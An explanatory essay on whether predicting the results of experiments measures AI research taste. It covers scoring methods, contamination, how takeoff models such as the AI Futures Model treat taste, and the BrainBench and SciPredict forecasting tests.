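# Predicting experimental outcomes as a measure of AI research taste

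## What research taste is and why forecasting might measure it

Research taste is skill at choosing problems, choosing and designing experiments, and drawing the right conclusions from them. Scientists have long talked about taste, and it now matters to AI forecasts because models of AI takeoff include a taste parameter. These models estimate how fast AI would improve once AI systems did AI research themselves, and their builders have set the parameter mostly by judgment. Outcome forecasting is one way to measure at least part of research taste. A language model reads a description of an experiment and predicts the result without having seen it, and an examiner compares the prediction with the real result and with human experts' predictions.

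Take a researcher who has ten ideas for improving a language model and enough processor time, or compute, to test two of them. Suppose that two of the ten would work. If she picks at random, she finds 0.4 working ideas on average, and 62% of the time she finds none. If she can tell which ideas are good, she finds both. To be sure of both without that skill she would need nearly five times the compute. A faster programmer would not help her, since the compute runs out after two tests however quickly somebody writes the code. (In a laboratory with idle machines and too few programmers, the opposite would hold.)

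According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models can already match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, which shifts the question to which experiments are worth running. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) describes the same need to choose, because language models propose ideas quickly and cheaply while training runs stay slow. So far, people still make these choices. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment of AI agents inside four frontier laboratories that found no sign that any laboratory had left its research agenda or budget to agents.

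### The parts of research taste

The definition covers several activities, and a person can be good at one and poor at another. Suppose researchers want a better small language model. They first choose a problem, such as making the model cheaper to train or better at long documents. They then propose experiments, such as a new learning-rate schedule or a stricter filter for duplicate text, and select the few that will get compute. For each experiment, they decide what baseline to compare with, how small the test model can be and how many repeats to run. When the results come in, they judge whether a gain of one per cent is real or the luck of a single run, and whether to continue or drop the idea. Experimental taste covers every step after the choice of problem.

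Definitions of research taste differ in scope. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of experimental taste, counts choosing problems, choosing experiments and interpreting results as taste, and separates these from implementation (writing code, debugging, running experiments). Anthropic similarly describes taste as knowing which problems matter, which results to trust, and when an approach is a dead end. Kanke defines it more narrowly, as the ability to judge, before the outcomes are known, which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. *Practicing AI research* uses the term for little more than the choice of topic, and groups experiment design with execution as a separate skill. In *How to do research*, the machine learning researcher John Schulman also uses "taste" to mean the ability to choose problems, which he ranks above raw technical skill. In a forecasting test,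 the model doesn't choose the problem, so its score carries little information about taste in Schulman's sense.

Forecasting bears much more directly on selection. Brain Pickings' *On Scientific Taste* (2012) describes a person with taste as someone who sees further than others into where a line of work is leading, perhaps without being able to give reasons, and adds that only the results can show how reliable such feelings are. Outcome forecasting checks predictions against results in this way. A typical question, from the data of Bansal and colleagues, concerns a simple text classifier with a log loss (an error measure, lower is better) of 0.432. A language model proposes adding a second classifier and averaging the two sets of predictions. The forecaster must predict the new log loss, which turned out to be 0.361.

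A question like this has a right answer, unlike the question of how novel or exciting an idea is. Kanke describes a pair of studies on ideas from language models. Experts rated these ideas as more novel than human ideas, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out.

The forecaster also writes no code, so strong programming cannot make up for weak judgment. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* that a model may explain or implement a standard training technique without knowing how it affects a training run.

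Forecasting is also cheaper than running experiments. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) paid 25 experts $50 each to judge pairs of research ideas, at about nine minutes a judgment. An expert attempt at a single TasteVal task, which included real experiments, cost $9,123 on average. Published results can supply many forecasting questions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 benchmark leaderboards. Once the outcomes are recorded, every new model can answer the same questions. Experts can answer them too, and their score under stated conditions is the expert baseline.

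### From a forecast to faster research

Anyone who reads a forecasting score as a measure of research taste, and then puts it into a takeoff model, relies on a chain of three claims:

1. The model's forecasts are accurate.
2. Accurate forecasts lead to better choices of experiment.
3. Better choices speed up research by the amount that the takeoff model assumes.

Forecasting tests provide evidence of accuracy. Jaffe and Sherburn argue that accuracy leads to better choices of experiment, because a researcher who can predict a result does not need to run the experiment and can use the compute on experiments whose outcome is uncertain. But a forecaster may get most of its score from easy questions, by telling broken ideas from sound ones, while a researcher with ten ideas is choosing among ten that all look sound. Kanke found a similar gap in six models, whose forecasts beat a base rate but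 whose top choices were not shown to be better than the experiment they had written first.

An experiment that is likely to succeed is not always worth running. The researcher should run the idea with the highest forecast if she wants the best possible score by Friday, but she would learn nothing from a test that is bound to succeed if she is deciding whether a direction deserves a year of work. Kanke argues that small exploratory experiments are useful only if the outcome is not obvious in advance. A good forecaster with well-calibrated uncertainty has the information it needs for either decision, but it still has to know which one it is making.

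How much good taste speeds up AI research also depends on what limits a laboratory's progress. Choosing better experiments helps most when the limit is compute for experiments, and less when it is the final large training run or people's time. Anthropic argues that AI development would accelerate even if its models never acquired good taste, because most progress is incremental and depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how fast. If that is right, taste matters less than it does in some takeoff models. It would still be valuable, because where progress depends on the number of experiments, a researcher who needs half as many to make the same progress in effect doubles the number the laboratory can run.

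### How to score a forecast

In the simplest test, the forecaster reads two ideas with the same goal, such as two methods for jailbreaking a language model (getting it to ignore its safety rules), and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs the forecaster gets right.

Random guessing scores 50% on average on such a test if each pair is answered once. But language models often change their answer when the two ideas swap places, so Wen and colleagues give the model every pair in both orders and count inconsistent answers as wrong. Under that rule, a model that guesses randomly each time scores 25% on average, and one that always names the first idea scores zero. A model's score of 45% may therefore reflect some real insight, and it isn't equivalent to 45% from a person who answered each pair once. Random scores also vary more when there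 are fewer pairs. With one guess per pair, they would fall between roughly 35% and 65% in 19 tests out of 20 on the 45 pairs Wen and colleagues gave their experts. On their full set of 1,585 pairs, the range shrinks to about 47.5% to 52.5%.

Pairwise accuracy gives a narrow win the same weight as a huge one. When the forecaster predicts a number, the usual measure is the correlation *r* between predicted and actual results, which is 1 if all the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in actual results that a straight-line fit to the predictions accounts for. A correlation of 0.5 therefore gives an R² of 0.25.

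R² affects how much a researcher gains by ranking many ideas by her forecasts and running the top one. Bansal and colleagues note that if forecasts and results jointly follow a bell curve, her pick will on average achieve a fraction *r* = √R² of the best idea's gain, with both gains measured from the average idea. This is because an idea whose forecast is one standard deviation above average will, on average, have a result only *r* standard deviations above average. With an R² of 0.25, she gets half of the available gain. The same assumption gives a rough conversion from R² to pairwise accuracy, 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, which is two-thirds when R² is 0.25.

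Bansal and colleagues also report the slope of the fitted line, because R² would stay the same if every predicted change were halved. The slope is below 1 when predicted changes are smaller than the real ones. A forecaster with partial knowledge does best to stay near the average, so its predictions should vary less than the results do, and a slope below 1 is not always an error.

Other tests use similar measures. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports the mean absolute error and the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings of predicted and actual results. Zhao and colleagues have forecasters see the first fifth of a training curve and predict the rest. Their skill score is 0 for a forecast no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 for a perfect forecast. Even an ideal forecaster would make some error, called the noise floor, because repeated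 runs of the same experiment give different results.

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the experiments to which it gives a 70% chance of success do succeed. Calibration matters to anyone who wants to use forecasts to skip experiments, because researchers who rely on a model that is right only 70% of the time when its confidence is 95% will discard good ideas. An accurate model is not necessarily well calibrated. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test in the natural sciences, models were about as accurate as domain experts but badly miscalibrated.

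Calibration also doesn't guarantee usefulness. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration on this one election is much worse, but her forecast is clearly better.

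The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), reflects this. Lower is better, and the average over the 100 cardinals is about 0.0099 for the first forecaster and 0.0085 for the second. But Brier scores from tests with different base rates are not comparable, because someone who only states the base rate will score 0.25 on coin-toss questions and under 0.05 on events that happen one time in twenty.

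### Results the model may already have seen

All these measures assume that the forecaster does not already know the answer. If a language model's training text contains the result of an experiment, the model may recall the result instead of predicting it, a problem called contamination. The usual defence is to test only on results from after the training cut-off, the date at which the training text ends. Wen and colleagues required at least one idea in every test pair to date from after 1 June 2024, the cut-off of their base model GPT-4.1, and restricted the model's literature search to earlier papers.

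Stated cut-offs are not fully reliable. Paleka and colleagues report that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023 gave the date of a mid-November meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi when its instructions put the cut-off a month later, though they concede that it may have guessed from earlier news. Developers may also train a model on material newer than its main body of training text. The safe bound is therefore the model's release date. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, so for pairs dated between its stated cut-off and its release, the stated cut-off is the only evidence that the model had not seen them.

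A model can learn an experiment's outcome without having read about the experiment. If a training method wins, later papers adopt it as their default, and a model that has read those papers will tend to favour it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leaked knowledge as a shift in the forecast towards the true outcome. A shift of half the distance to the outcome removes three quarters of the squared error.

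A drop in scores on questions from after a model's cut-off is not by itself evidence of leakage, because models legitimately know more about the period close to their cut-off, which produces the same pattern. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this comparison on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cut-off, so that no answer could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions.

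The cleaner remedy is to use unpublished results. For this reason, Wen and colleagues added 35 unpublished ideas, and Bansal and colleagues ran new experiments. But the latter's tasks were past competitions from the website Kaggle with public leaderboards, so a model may well have read which kinds of solution did well there, even though it cannot have read the outcome of the particular change it has to judge.

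## The taste parameter in models of AI takeoff

The AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues released in December 2025, has a separate variable for research taste. The model forecasts when AI systems will do all of a leading laboratory's coding, when they will match its best researchers, and how quickly they will improve after that.

### From taste to better software

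The model's central quantity is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, *S*. A laboratory that doubles *S* while using the same amount of training compute doubles its effective compute.

Efficiency improves through experiments. Experiment throughput, roughly how fast a laboratory runs experiments, depends on coding labour and experiment compute, both with diminishing returns. At the default settings, ten times the experiment compute counts as 4.5 times as much (10^0.65), and ten times as many coders working in parallel count as about 3.2 times as many (10^0.5). Because each extra coder adds less when compute is fixed, the builders expect taste to drive most of the acceleration once AI systems do all the coding.

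Taste multiplies throughput:

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

Effort then raises efficiency at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1−β) × research effort

Dividing both sides by *S* gives the percentage growth rate, which is research effort divided by *S*^β. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. In the builders' median case β is 0.315, so each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate that a given effort produces by about a fifth. To keep the growth rate constant, the laboratory needs 24% more effort after every doubling.

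The model also contains a feedback loop. More efficient software increases effective compute, AI systems trained with more effective compute have better taste, and better taste raises research effort.

### The scale of taste

The median researcher has a taste of 1. The builders assume that taste is lognormal (its logarithm follows a bell curve) and that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. The 3.7 is based on people's estimates, not on measured output. That percentile is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.5. A researcher two standard deviations above the median has a taste of 2.3.

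An AI system's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations for every tenfold increase in effective compute. Taste is therefore proportional to effective compute raised to a power *m*, the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. The median value of *m* is 0.248, so taste doubles after about four doublings of effective compute, a sixteenfold increase. A tenfold increase multiplies taste by about 1.8, which is a rise of 1.35 standard deviations.

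The model applies this rule far outside the human range. One of its milestones is a "superintelligent AI researcher", whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median. If the best human is at 3.1 standard deviations, the milestone is at 9.3, where taste is 3.7³, or about 51. Survey answers from twelve people suggest that a standard deviation is worth about the same near the top of the human range as across its upper half, but no survey can test this at 9.3 standard deviations. The model also caps taste so that growth eventually flattens.

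The models also need a figure for the taste of the whole laboratory. In them, AI systems replace every human whose taste is worse than theirs, and the laboratory's taste is the average over the researchers who remain. The first AI systems with any taste change little because they replace only the people with the worst taste. An average probably undervalues the best people, who set the direction for everyone else. The builders meant to replace the average with something better but ran out of time. They also do not model humans and AI systems complementing each other's judgment.

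### When better taste alone is enough

Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that both compute and coding stay fixed, so that only taste can improve. Effective compute then grows only through *S*, and taste grows in proportion to *S*^*m*. The growth rate of *S* is proportional to

*S*^*m* / *S*^β = *S*^(*m*−β)

If *m* is greater than β, each gain in efficiency improves taste by more than it raises the difficulty of the next gain, and growth speeds up (a taste-only singularity). If *m* equals β, growth continues at a constant percentage rate. If *m* is smaller, growth slows but doesn't stop.

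At the median values, *m* is less than β, so each doubling of *S* takes 2^(β−*m*) times as long as the one before, or about 5% longer. A doubling of taste takes about four doublings of *S*, and these increases compound, so each doubling of taste takes 20% longer than the last. But the uncertainty is wide, and with Lifland's settings the doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In 17% of simulations, each doubling takes less than 0.7 times as long as the one before, which requires *m* to be about twice β.

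Equivalently, a taste-only singularity requires a tenfold increase in effective compute to multiply taste by more than 10^0.315, or 2.07. The builders' best guess, the median, is 1.77. In standard deviations, the threshold is 1.7 and the median is 1.35.

*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues that a researcher with enough taste could work out the next design from experiments that others have already run. It also argues that if each doubling of taste takes less time than the last, improvements in taste will keep accelerating until conditions change.

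Kokotajlo and Lifland's earlier model, the *Takeoff Forecast* that accompanied their AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, had no equation for taste. It defines its milestones by the gap between a median and a top researcher and forecasts how long humans alone would need to get from each milestone to the next. In that model, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last. The new model's median for this ratio is 1.2, and its builders attribute most of the change to a lower estimate of how quickly AI taste improves. They lowered that estimate because they had changed their method of estimating it, not because of an experiment on taste.

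A laboratory can still progress quickly without a taste-only singularity, because its compute keeps growing. In the median simulation, AI systems go from automating all coding to superintelligence in about five years.

A different objection concerns the power law itself. Researchers acquire taste by watching experiments succeed and fail, so their taste should depend on how many results they see and how much they learn from each. It should also go out of date, because a feel for what works in small models may mislead them about models a thousand times larger. If so, faster progress would make taste go out of date sooner, and the true *m* would be lower than a test at a fixed scale suggests. An AI system might partly compensate by learning from every result in the laboratory, which no human can do.

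### Choosing the best of several experiments

The AI Futures Model represents taste as a multiplier, without modeling how a researcher achieves it. An earlier simulation by the same group, described in *Pseudocode for the model*, includes an explicit mechanism. The simulation starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each experiment's design, programming, running and analysis times, and its expected gain in algorithmic efficiency, are drawn at random from lognormal distributions. The simulation represents the company as ten research teams, each of which can run up to three experiments at once.

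When a team is free to start another experiment, it draws *T* candidates at random and runs the one with the largest gain for the working time it needs. The team identifies the best candidate without error, so a team with a *T* of 1 picks at random and a higher *T* gives it more candidates to choose from. Once the team has analysed the result, the gain multiplies the company's efficiency and raises its effective compute. A hand-written schedule then shortens every step except the run itself, because better AI systems do more of the work.

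A *T* of 10 doesn't make a team ten times as productive, because the gain depends on how much experiments differ in value. If the logarithm of an experiment's value follows a normal distribution, the best of two draws is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten 1.54, and the best of a hundred 2.51. The table gives the value of a typical pick relative to a blind one, under two assumptions about the spread of experiments' values.

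| *T* | If one standard deviation doubles an experiment's value | If one standard deviation quadruples it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 32 |

To choose experiments 3.7 times better than chance, a team needs a *T* of about 21 if one standard deviation doubles an experiment's value, but only between 3 and 4 if it quadruples the value. Taste is worth much more in a field where a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest than in one where most give similar small gains.

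The mechanism is close to choosing from a list, and a forecaster's accuracy can be converted into a value of *T*. But the mechanism simplifies a great deal. Real researchers misjudge the candidates they see, and they don't draw them at random, since having good candidates in the first place is part of taste. The selection rule also ignores how long an experiment runs. All ten teams have the same taste, which *Pseudocode for the model* lists as something to change. Its constants were chosen so that the median run without automation looked roughly realistic.

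### Other ways to represent a better researcher

Davidson and Houlden use nearly the same law of motion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), but they have no variable for taste. They hold compute fixed and let software improvements increase the supply of AI labour. They define a doubling of software as an improvement that lets a laboratory run twice as many copies of its AI on the same compute. A gain in ability also counts as one doubling if it speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would.

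The conversion from ability to staff size can still work for very high ability, even though no number of average physicists would have replaced Einstein. Suppose that one standard deviation of ability speeds up research as much as tripling the staff. The calculation works if the next standard deviation brings an equal speed-up, whether or not a staff nine times the original size could achieve the same. This assumes that the returns to ability never shrink. The AI Futures Model makes the same assumption until taste nears its ceiling.

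In Davidson and Houlden's model, progress accelerates if *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles, is above 1. They start from an estimate by Epoch, an AI research institute, that the efficiency of training computer vision models doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They then double this figure because more efficient training also yields more capable models. They chose the factor of 2 based on estimates of about 1.7 from small machine learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Finally, they adjust up for improvements made after training and down for fixed compute and ideas that get harder to find, which brings their median estimate of *r* to 1.2.

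The other adjustments scale with the starting figure, so without the factor of 2 the median would be 0.6 and progress would slow down. The acceleration in their median case depends on how much greater model capability adds to research, and they call the assumptions behind this conversion speculative. Their medians imply that a tenfold increase in effective compute, spent on capability, speeds up research about fourfold, compared with 1.8 times through taste in the AI Futures Model. One of the two later checked the fourfold figure against survey answers, got a speedup of about 2.2 times, and conceded that they may have given researcher quality too much weight.

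In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt separates quality from quantity. He expects each tenfold increase in effective compute to give three times as many copies of an AI, each 1.25 times as fast and 1.2 standard deviations better within its profession. He also expresses the improvement in ranks: a tenfold increase in compute moves an AI up twentyfold, for example from 2,000th best to 100th. He prefers to use standard deviations for AIs above the human range, because a rank-based rule would underestimate their progress, but thinks ranks may fit better near the top of the human range.

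Greenblatt's evidence comes from tests that have human score distributions. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by between 0.5 and 1.4 standard deviations on four entrance-exam measures, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved by about one standard deviation on programming contests and on a mathematics competition. The relation between brain size and IQ gives a larger value of 2 to 6 standard deviations, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero gives 2 to 4. Greenblatt describes the error bars as huge.

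In the AI Futures Model, 1.2 standard deviations gives an *m* of 0.22, well below β, while 2 standard deviations gives 0.37, which is enough for a taste-only singularity. The range he considers therefore includes values with and without a singularity. None of his measures tests research, and taste probably improves at a different rate from exam results.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has no taste parameter. Its author, Thomas Kwa, counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, about six of which exist only to represent taste. His own model has eight in total. He treats early research taste as continuous with the planning that goes into coding, and ignores later research taste. His model still predicts that AI systems will automate 99% of AI research and development around 2032, so a forecast of that date doesn't need a taste parameter.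 The parameter matters much more for forecasting what happens afterwards, and Kwa presents his model as a forecast of automation, not takeoff.

### Which numbers are guesses

The AI Futures Model is based on little data, as its developers acknowledge. Only some of its parameters come from measurements, and the rest are intuitive guesses. To estimate the growth rate of taste, the developers looked at how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on various other measures. In their sensitivity analysis, this rate strongly affects the time from automated coding to superintelligence.

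The starting level is harder to defend. Kokotajlo describes the method as choosing a length of coding task and guessing how much skill at selecting experiments goes with it. As a check, he looked at May 2030, when AI makes coding ten times as fast in his own forecast. The AI systems at that point had the taste of a median researcher at an AI company, which seemed about right to him. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, two of its authors similarly judge that the first superhuman coder will have at least median taste.

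β is uncertain too. METR uses a range from 0.3 to 1 and describes its parameter values as basically educated guesses. At the median *m* of 0.248, even the lowest β in that range rules out a taste-only singularity. At the highest, a tenfold increase in effective compute would have to multiply taste by more than ten. A perfect measurement of taste would therefore leave half of the condition open. Kokotajlo expected in December 2025 that disputes over how to model takeoff would matter more, for the time being, than evidence about particular parameters.

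### What a test would have to supply

Pairwise accuracy doesn't appear in any of these equations. To replace the guesses, a test would have to provide a level of taste relative to humans, a rate of growth, and a unit of research output.

The level of taste is an AI system's position among human researchers, in percentiles or standard deviations. It determines how much taste the first automated coder has at the start of a takeoff model. The humans who take the test have to resemble the researchers in the model, because an AI system that matches the median graduate student may be well below the median employee of a leading laboratory.

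Measuring how fast taste grows with effective compute would require giving the same test to several AI systems whose effective compute is known. The median estimate is 1.35 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute, and the threshold for a taste-only singularity is 1.7. Two systems a hundredfold apart would therefore differ by 2.7 standard deviations at the first rate and 3.4 at the second. Distinguishing between these would require a good expert baseline. With 25 experts, as many as Wen and colleagues recruited, the standard deviation of human scores would have a standard error of about 14%, more than half the relative difference between the two rates.

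The taste parameter's unit is the easiest part to get wrong. A commenter on *AI 2027 is a bet against Amdahl's law* guesses that the best employee of an AI company uses compute ten times as well as the median one. On that guess, an AI whose lead over the best employee is twice the best employee's lead over the median, on a log scale, would use compute 100 times as well as the best employee. In the AI Futures Model's units, the same AI would have only about 14 times the best employee's taste.

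Much of the difference comes from the units. Ten times the compute raises experiment throughput by at most 4.5 times in the model, so a tenfold advantage in using compute is equivalent to a taste of at most 4.5, which is not far from 3.7. TasteVal measures taste in compute and had to make a similar conversion to rerun the model with its own figures. Entering the factor of ten directly as taste, with the best employee at 3.1 standard deviations, would raise *m* to 0.44 and make the median case a taste-only singularity. After the conversion, *m* is at most 0.28, which is too low for a taste-only singularity in the median case.

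## Forecasting results in neuroscience and the natural sciences

A takeoff model needs an estimate of how an AI system ranks among human researchers. BrainBench, an early test of outcome forecasting, compares the two directly, but in neuroscience rather than machine learning. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) gave language models and neuroscientists pairs of abstracts, each containing a real abstract and a copy with a different result. On average, the models picked the real abstract 81.4% of the time and the neuroscientists 63.4%.

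Language models look much worse in *SciPredict*, a later test in physics, biology and chemistry. They scored between 14% and 26%, while experts scored about 20%. Both tests were meant to measure the same skill, so the difference needs explaining.

### How BrainBench works

The abstracts come from the 2023 volume of the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Neuroscientists on the team altered 200 of them, and GPT-4 altered another 100. Both left the background and methods alone and changed the main result with as few edits as possible, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases". They also had to change any later mention of the result so that the abstract didn't contradict itself. The new result had to be clearly false. The instructions to GPT-4 give the example of a brain-imaging study of learning whose abstract mentions the hippocampus but not the striatum.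 Naming the striatum in the altered version would be a bad edit, because it may also have been active but gone unreported.

The experts read both versions and clicked on the one they believed. The models did not answer a question at all. Luo and colleagues fed them each version separately and measured its perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. A model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text *X* of *t* tokens, the perplexity is

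PPL(*X*) = exp[ −(1/*t*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | all earlier tokens) ]

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. Because the model processed each version separately, their order could not affect the choice.

This procedure amounts to forecasting the study's results. If the two versions are equally long, the model assigns a higher probability to the one with the lower perplexity. The probability of an abstract is the probability of its background and methods, times the probability of its results given that background and those methods. The first factor is the same for both versions, so the choice depends on which results the model assigns a higher probability, given the background and methods.

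A model can score a point even when the perplexities of the two abstracts are nearly equal. Suppose that the abstracts are 250 tokens long and differ in one word, that the model gives the true word a probability of 0.3 and the false word 0.2, and that the rest of the text is equally likely either way. The two perplexities then differ by less than 0.2%.

### The experts and the scores

Luo and colleagues recruited 202 neuroscientists through social media and an email newsletter. They kept 171 after dropping people who failed the attention checks, never used the rating sliders or admitted to cheating. The group included 51 doctoral students, 43 postdoctoral researchers and 43 faculty or academic staff. On average, the 171 participants had ten years of research experience. Each person judged nine pairs, six of them with human-made alterations. After removing answers given in under five seconds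 or on abstracts the participant recognised, the team had 1,011 answers on the 200 human-made pairs, or about five per pair.

All 15 models beat the experts' average, and the models did better than the experts in each of five subfields. When the team counted only the answers in the top fifth for self-reported expertise, the experts' accuracy rose to 66.2%. A group of experts would do better than an individual. If five experts voted on each pair, made independent errors and found all pairs equally hard, they would get about 74% right, still below the models.

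The models were open ones from 2022 and 2023, such as Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. Those with seven billion parameters did about as well as models ten or more times their size. Versions tuned for conversation scored two to four percentage points lower than the base versions, and Luo and colleagues suspect that this tuning hinders scientific inference. But the tuning may only distort the probabilities a model assigns to ordinary text, in which case the lower scores would reflect a flaw in perplexity as a measure.

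The team then trained Mistral-7B, one of the small models, on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022 and called the result BrainGPT. Its accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, a net gain of six correct choices on 200 pairs. Luo and colleagues describe the improvement as significant, but their test compared the perplexity of the true abstracts before and after training, not the number of correct choices. The very low *p*-value therefore shows that BrainGPT had become more familiar with neuroscience prose, but it is much less certain that it had also become better at forecasting.

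Every model was more often right when the gap between the two perplexities was larger, just as the experts were more often right when they rated their confidence higher. To test the models, the team ranked the pairs by the size of the gap, split them into 20 groups and compared the accuracy of each group. The team calls this pattern calibration, but it is weaker than calibration in the usual sense because perplexity gaps rank the forecasts without assigning them probabilities.

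Models and experts had difficulty with different pairs. The correlation between difficulty rankings averaged 0.75 for two models, but only 0.15 for a model and the experts. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because five answers per pair give only a rough measure of difficulty for people. But if humans and models really do make different errors, they should do better together than either does alone, and Luo and colleagues report this result on BrainBench.

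### Whether the models had read the answers

A model trained on the real abstract would predict it better than the altered one, so contamination could produce the same high scores. The team's main check compares a text's perplexity, which is low when the model predicts the text well, with how much zlib, a general-purpose compression program, can compress it. If a text has low perplexity but compresses badly, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not.

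This is weaker evidence than it seems, because scientific articles known to be in the training data of some of the models, whose data are public, didn't stand out either. Luo and colleagues conclude that a model retains an article it has seen once as a general pattern rather than as text it can recite. They may be right, but then the check would also miss a model that had seen the BrainBench abstracts once, and a single exposure might be enough to change a choice that depends on a difference of a fraction of a per cent.

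Other evidence against memorisation is stronger. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although early papers had more time to end up in training data. The Galactica models, released in 2022 before the journal published any of the abstracts, also beat the experts, though their training data could have included preprints. The most convincing evidence comes from small models that the team trained from scratch on neuroscience publications up to 2022, without preprints or any BrainBench abstract. These models still scored above the experts, which memorisation can't explain.

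The team also tested whether the models used the whole abstract or only the altered sentence. When they repeated the test with single sentences that contained an altered result, accuracy fell sharply. It also fell significantly when they mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield. They take this as strong evidence that the models combine the result with the background and methods. Some of the fall in the single-sentence test may instead occur because many abstracts contain several altered passages. A model that reads the full text can add up the evidence from all of them, while the single-sentence test scores each passage alone and averages the scores.

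### Is spotting the altered abstract the same as forecasting?

Wen and colleagues dismiss the BrainBench task as easy, pointing out that even a fine-tuned model with seven billion parameters gets more than 80% right. In their own test, the two summaries of machine learning ideas are written independently and contain no results.

A small model's high score alone doesn't prove that a task is easy, since the model may be good at it. The experts, who had a decade of experience on average, got more than a third of the pairs wrong. The objection is more convincing given a later study by the BrainBench team. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) took GPT-2, a 2019 language model that nobody would ask to plan an experiment, and trained versions of it on twenty years of neuroscience papers. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, matched the human experts on BrainBench,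 and the largest, with 774 million, beat them.

*Beyond Human-Like Processing* also reports training the same models on the same papers with every text reversed letter by letter, then testing them on reversed abstracts. These models had higher perplexity on the reversed text, but they chose the true abstract slightly more often than the models trained on normal text, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper concludes that the models are general pattern learners and that their success is not evidence of human-like understanding. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the experiment by reversing the order of tokens instead of letters, and also finds similar scores in both directions.

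A model that reads an abstract backwards meets the conclusion first, then the results, and the methods only after that. It therefore can't be predicting the results from the methods. What it can do is judge how well the parts fit together. In probability theory the two come to the same thing, because

P(methods) × P(results | methods) = P(results) × P(methods | results)

and both sides are the probability of the whole text. A perfect model would make the same choice in either direction.

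If an abstract contained only methods and results, judging the fit would be as good as forecasting. But real abstracts also contain background, which authors write after they know the result and usually choose to prepare the reader for it. An abstract that opens with three sentences on how a brain region suppresses fear is unlikely to end with the region increasing it. BrainBench keeps such openings in both versions of an abstract. The test with the context removed doesn't show whether a model used the study's design or these hints, because it removes both. A researcher planning an experiment has the design but no abstract written with hindsight.

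The format is also limited as a measure of research taste because every abstract reports something that a journal considered worth publishing. The reader can assume that the study found an effect and only has to work out which one, whereas researchers choosing what to run next often need to predict whether there will be any effect at all.

The format is defensible if, as Luo and colleagues suspect, results in neuroscience depend on many noisy signals from different subfields rather than on a chain of deductions. A model that has learned the patterns in the literature well could then really forecast results, even if it reasons little, and it would have learned in training roughly what a scientist learns from years of reading. It is unclear how far this ability carries over to experiments that break with the literature. Luo and colleagues warn that scientists may abandon a study because a model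 predicts against their hypothesis, and so miss a discovery that the model failed to predict.

### Open questions in physics, biology and chemistry

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, published *SciPredict*, a set of 405 questions, in January 2026. Each question describes an experiment and what the researchers measured, and asks for the outcome. The questions come from papers that appeared after 31 March 2025. Half are in biology, a quarter in physics and a quarter in chemistry. Experts spent 7,380 hours writing and reviewing them, at a cost of $336,000.

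Only 40% of the questions are multiple choice, with three or four options. Another 32% require an answer in words, which a language model marks against an expert's checklist, and 28% require a number within a set range. One numerical question is how far the output of a lithium niobate light modulator drifts in 16 minutes, and answers between 7.2 and 8.8 decibels count as correct.

The best of 15 models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, answered 25.3% correctly. A separate group of experts got 20.3%, or 82 questions. A lead of five points on 405 questions is less than twice its standard error, and nearly all of it comes from chemistry:

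| | Biology | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| Human experts | 23.2% | 26.0% | 8.8% |

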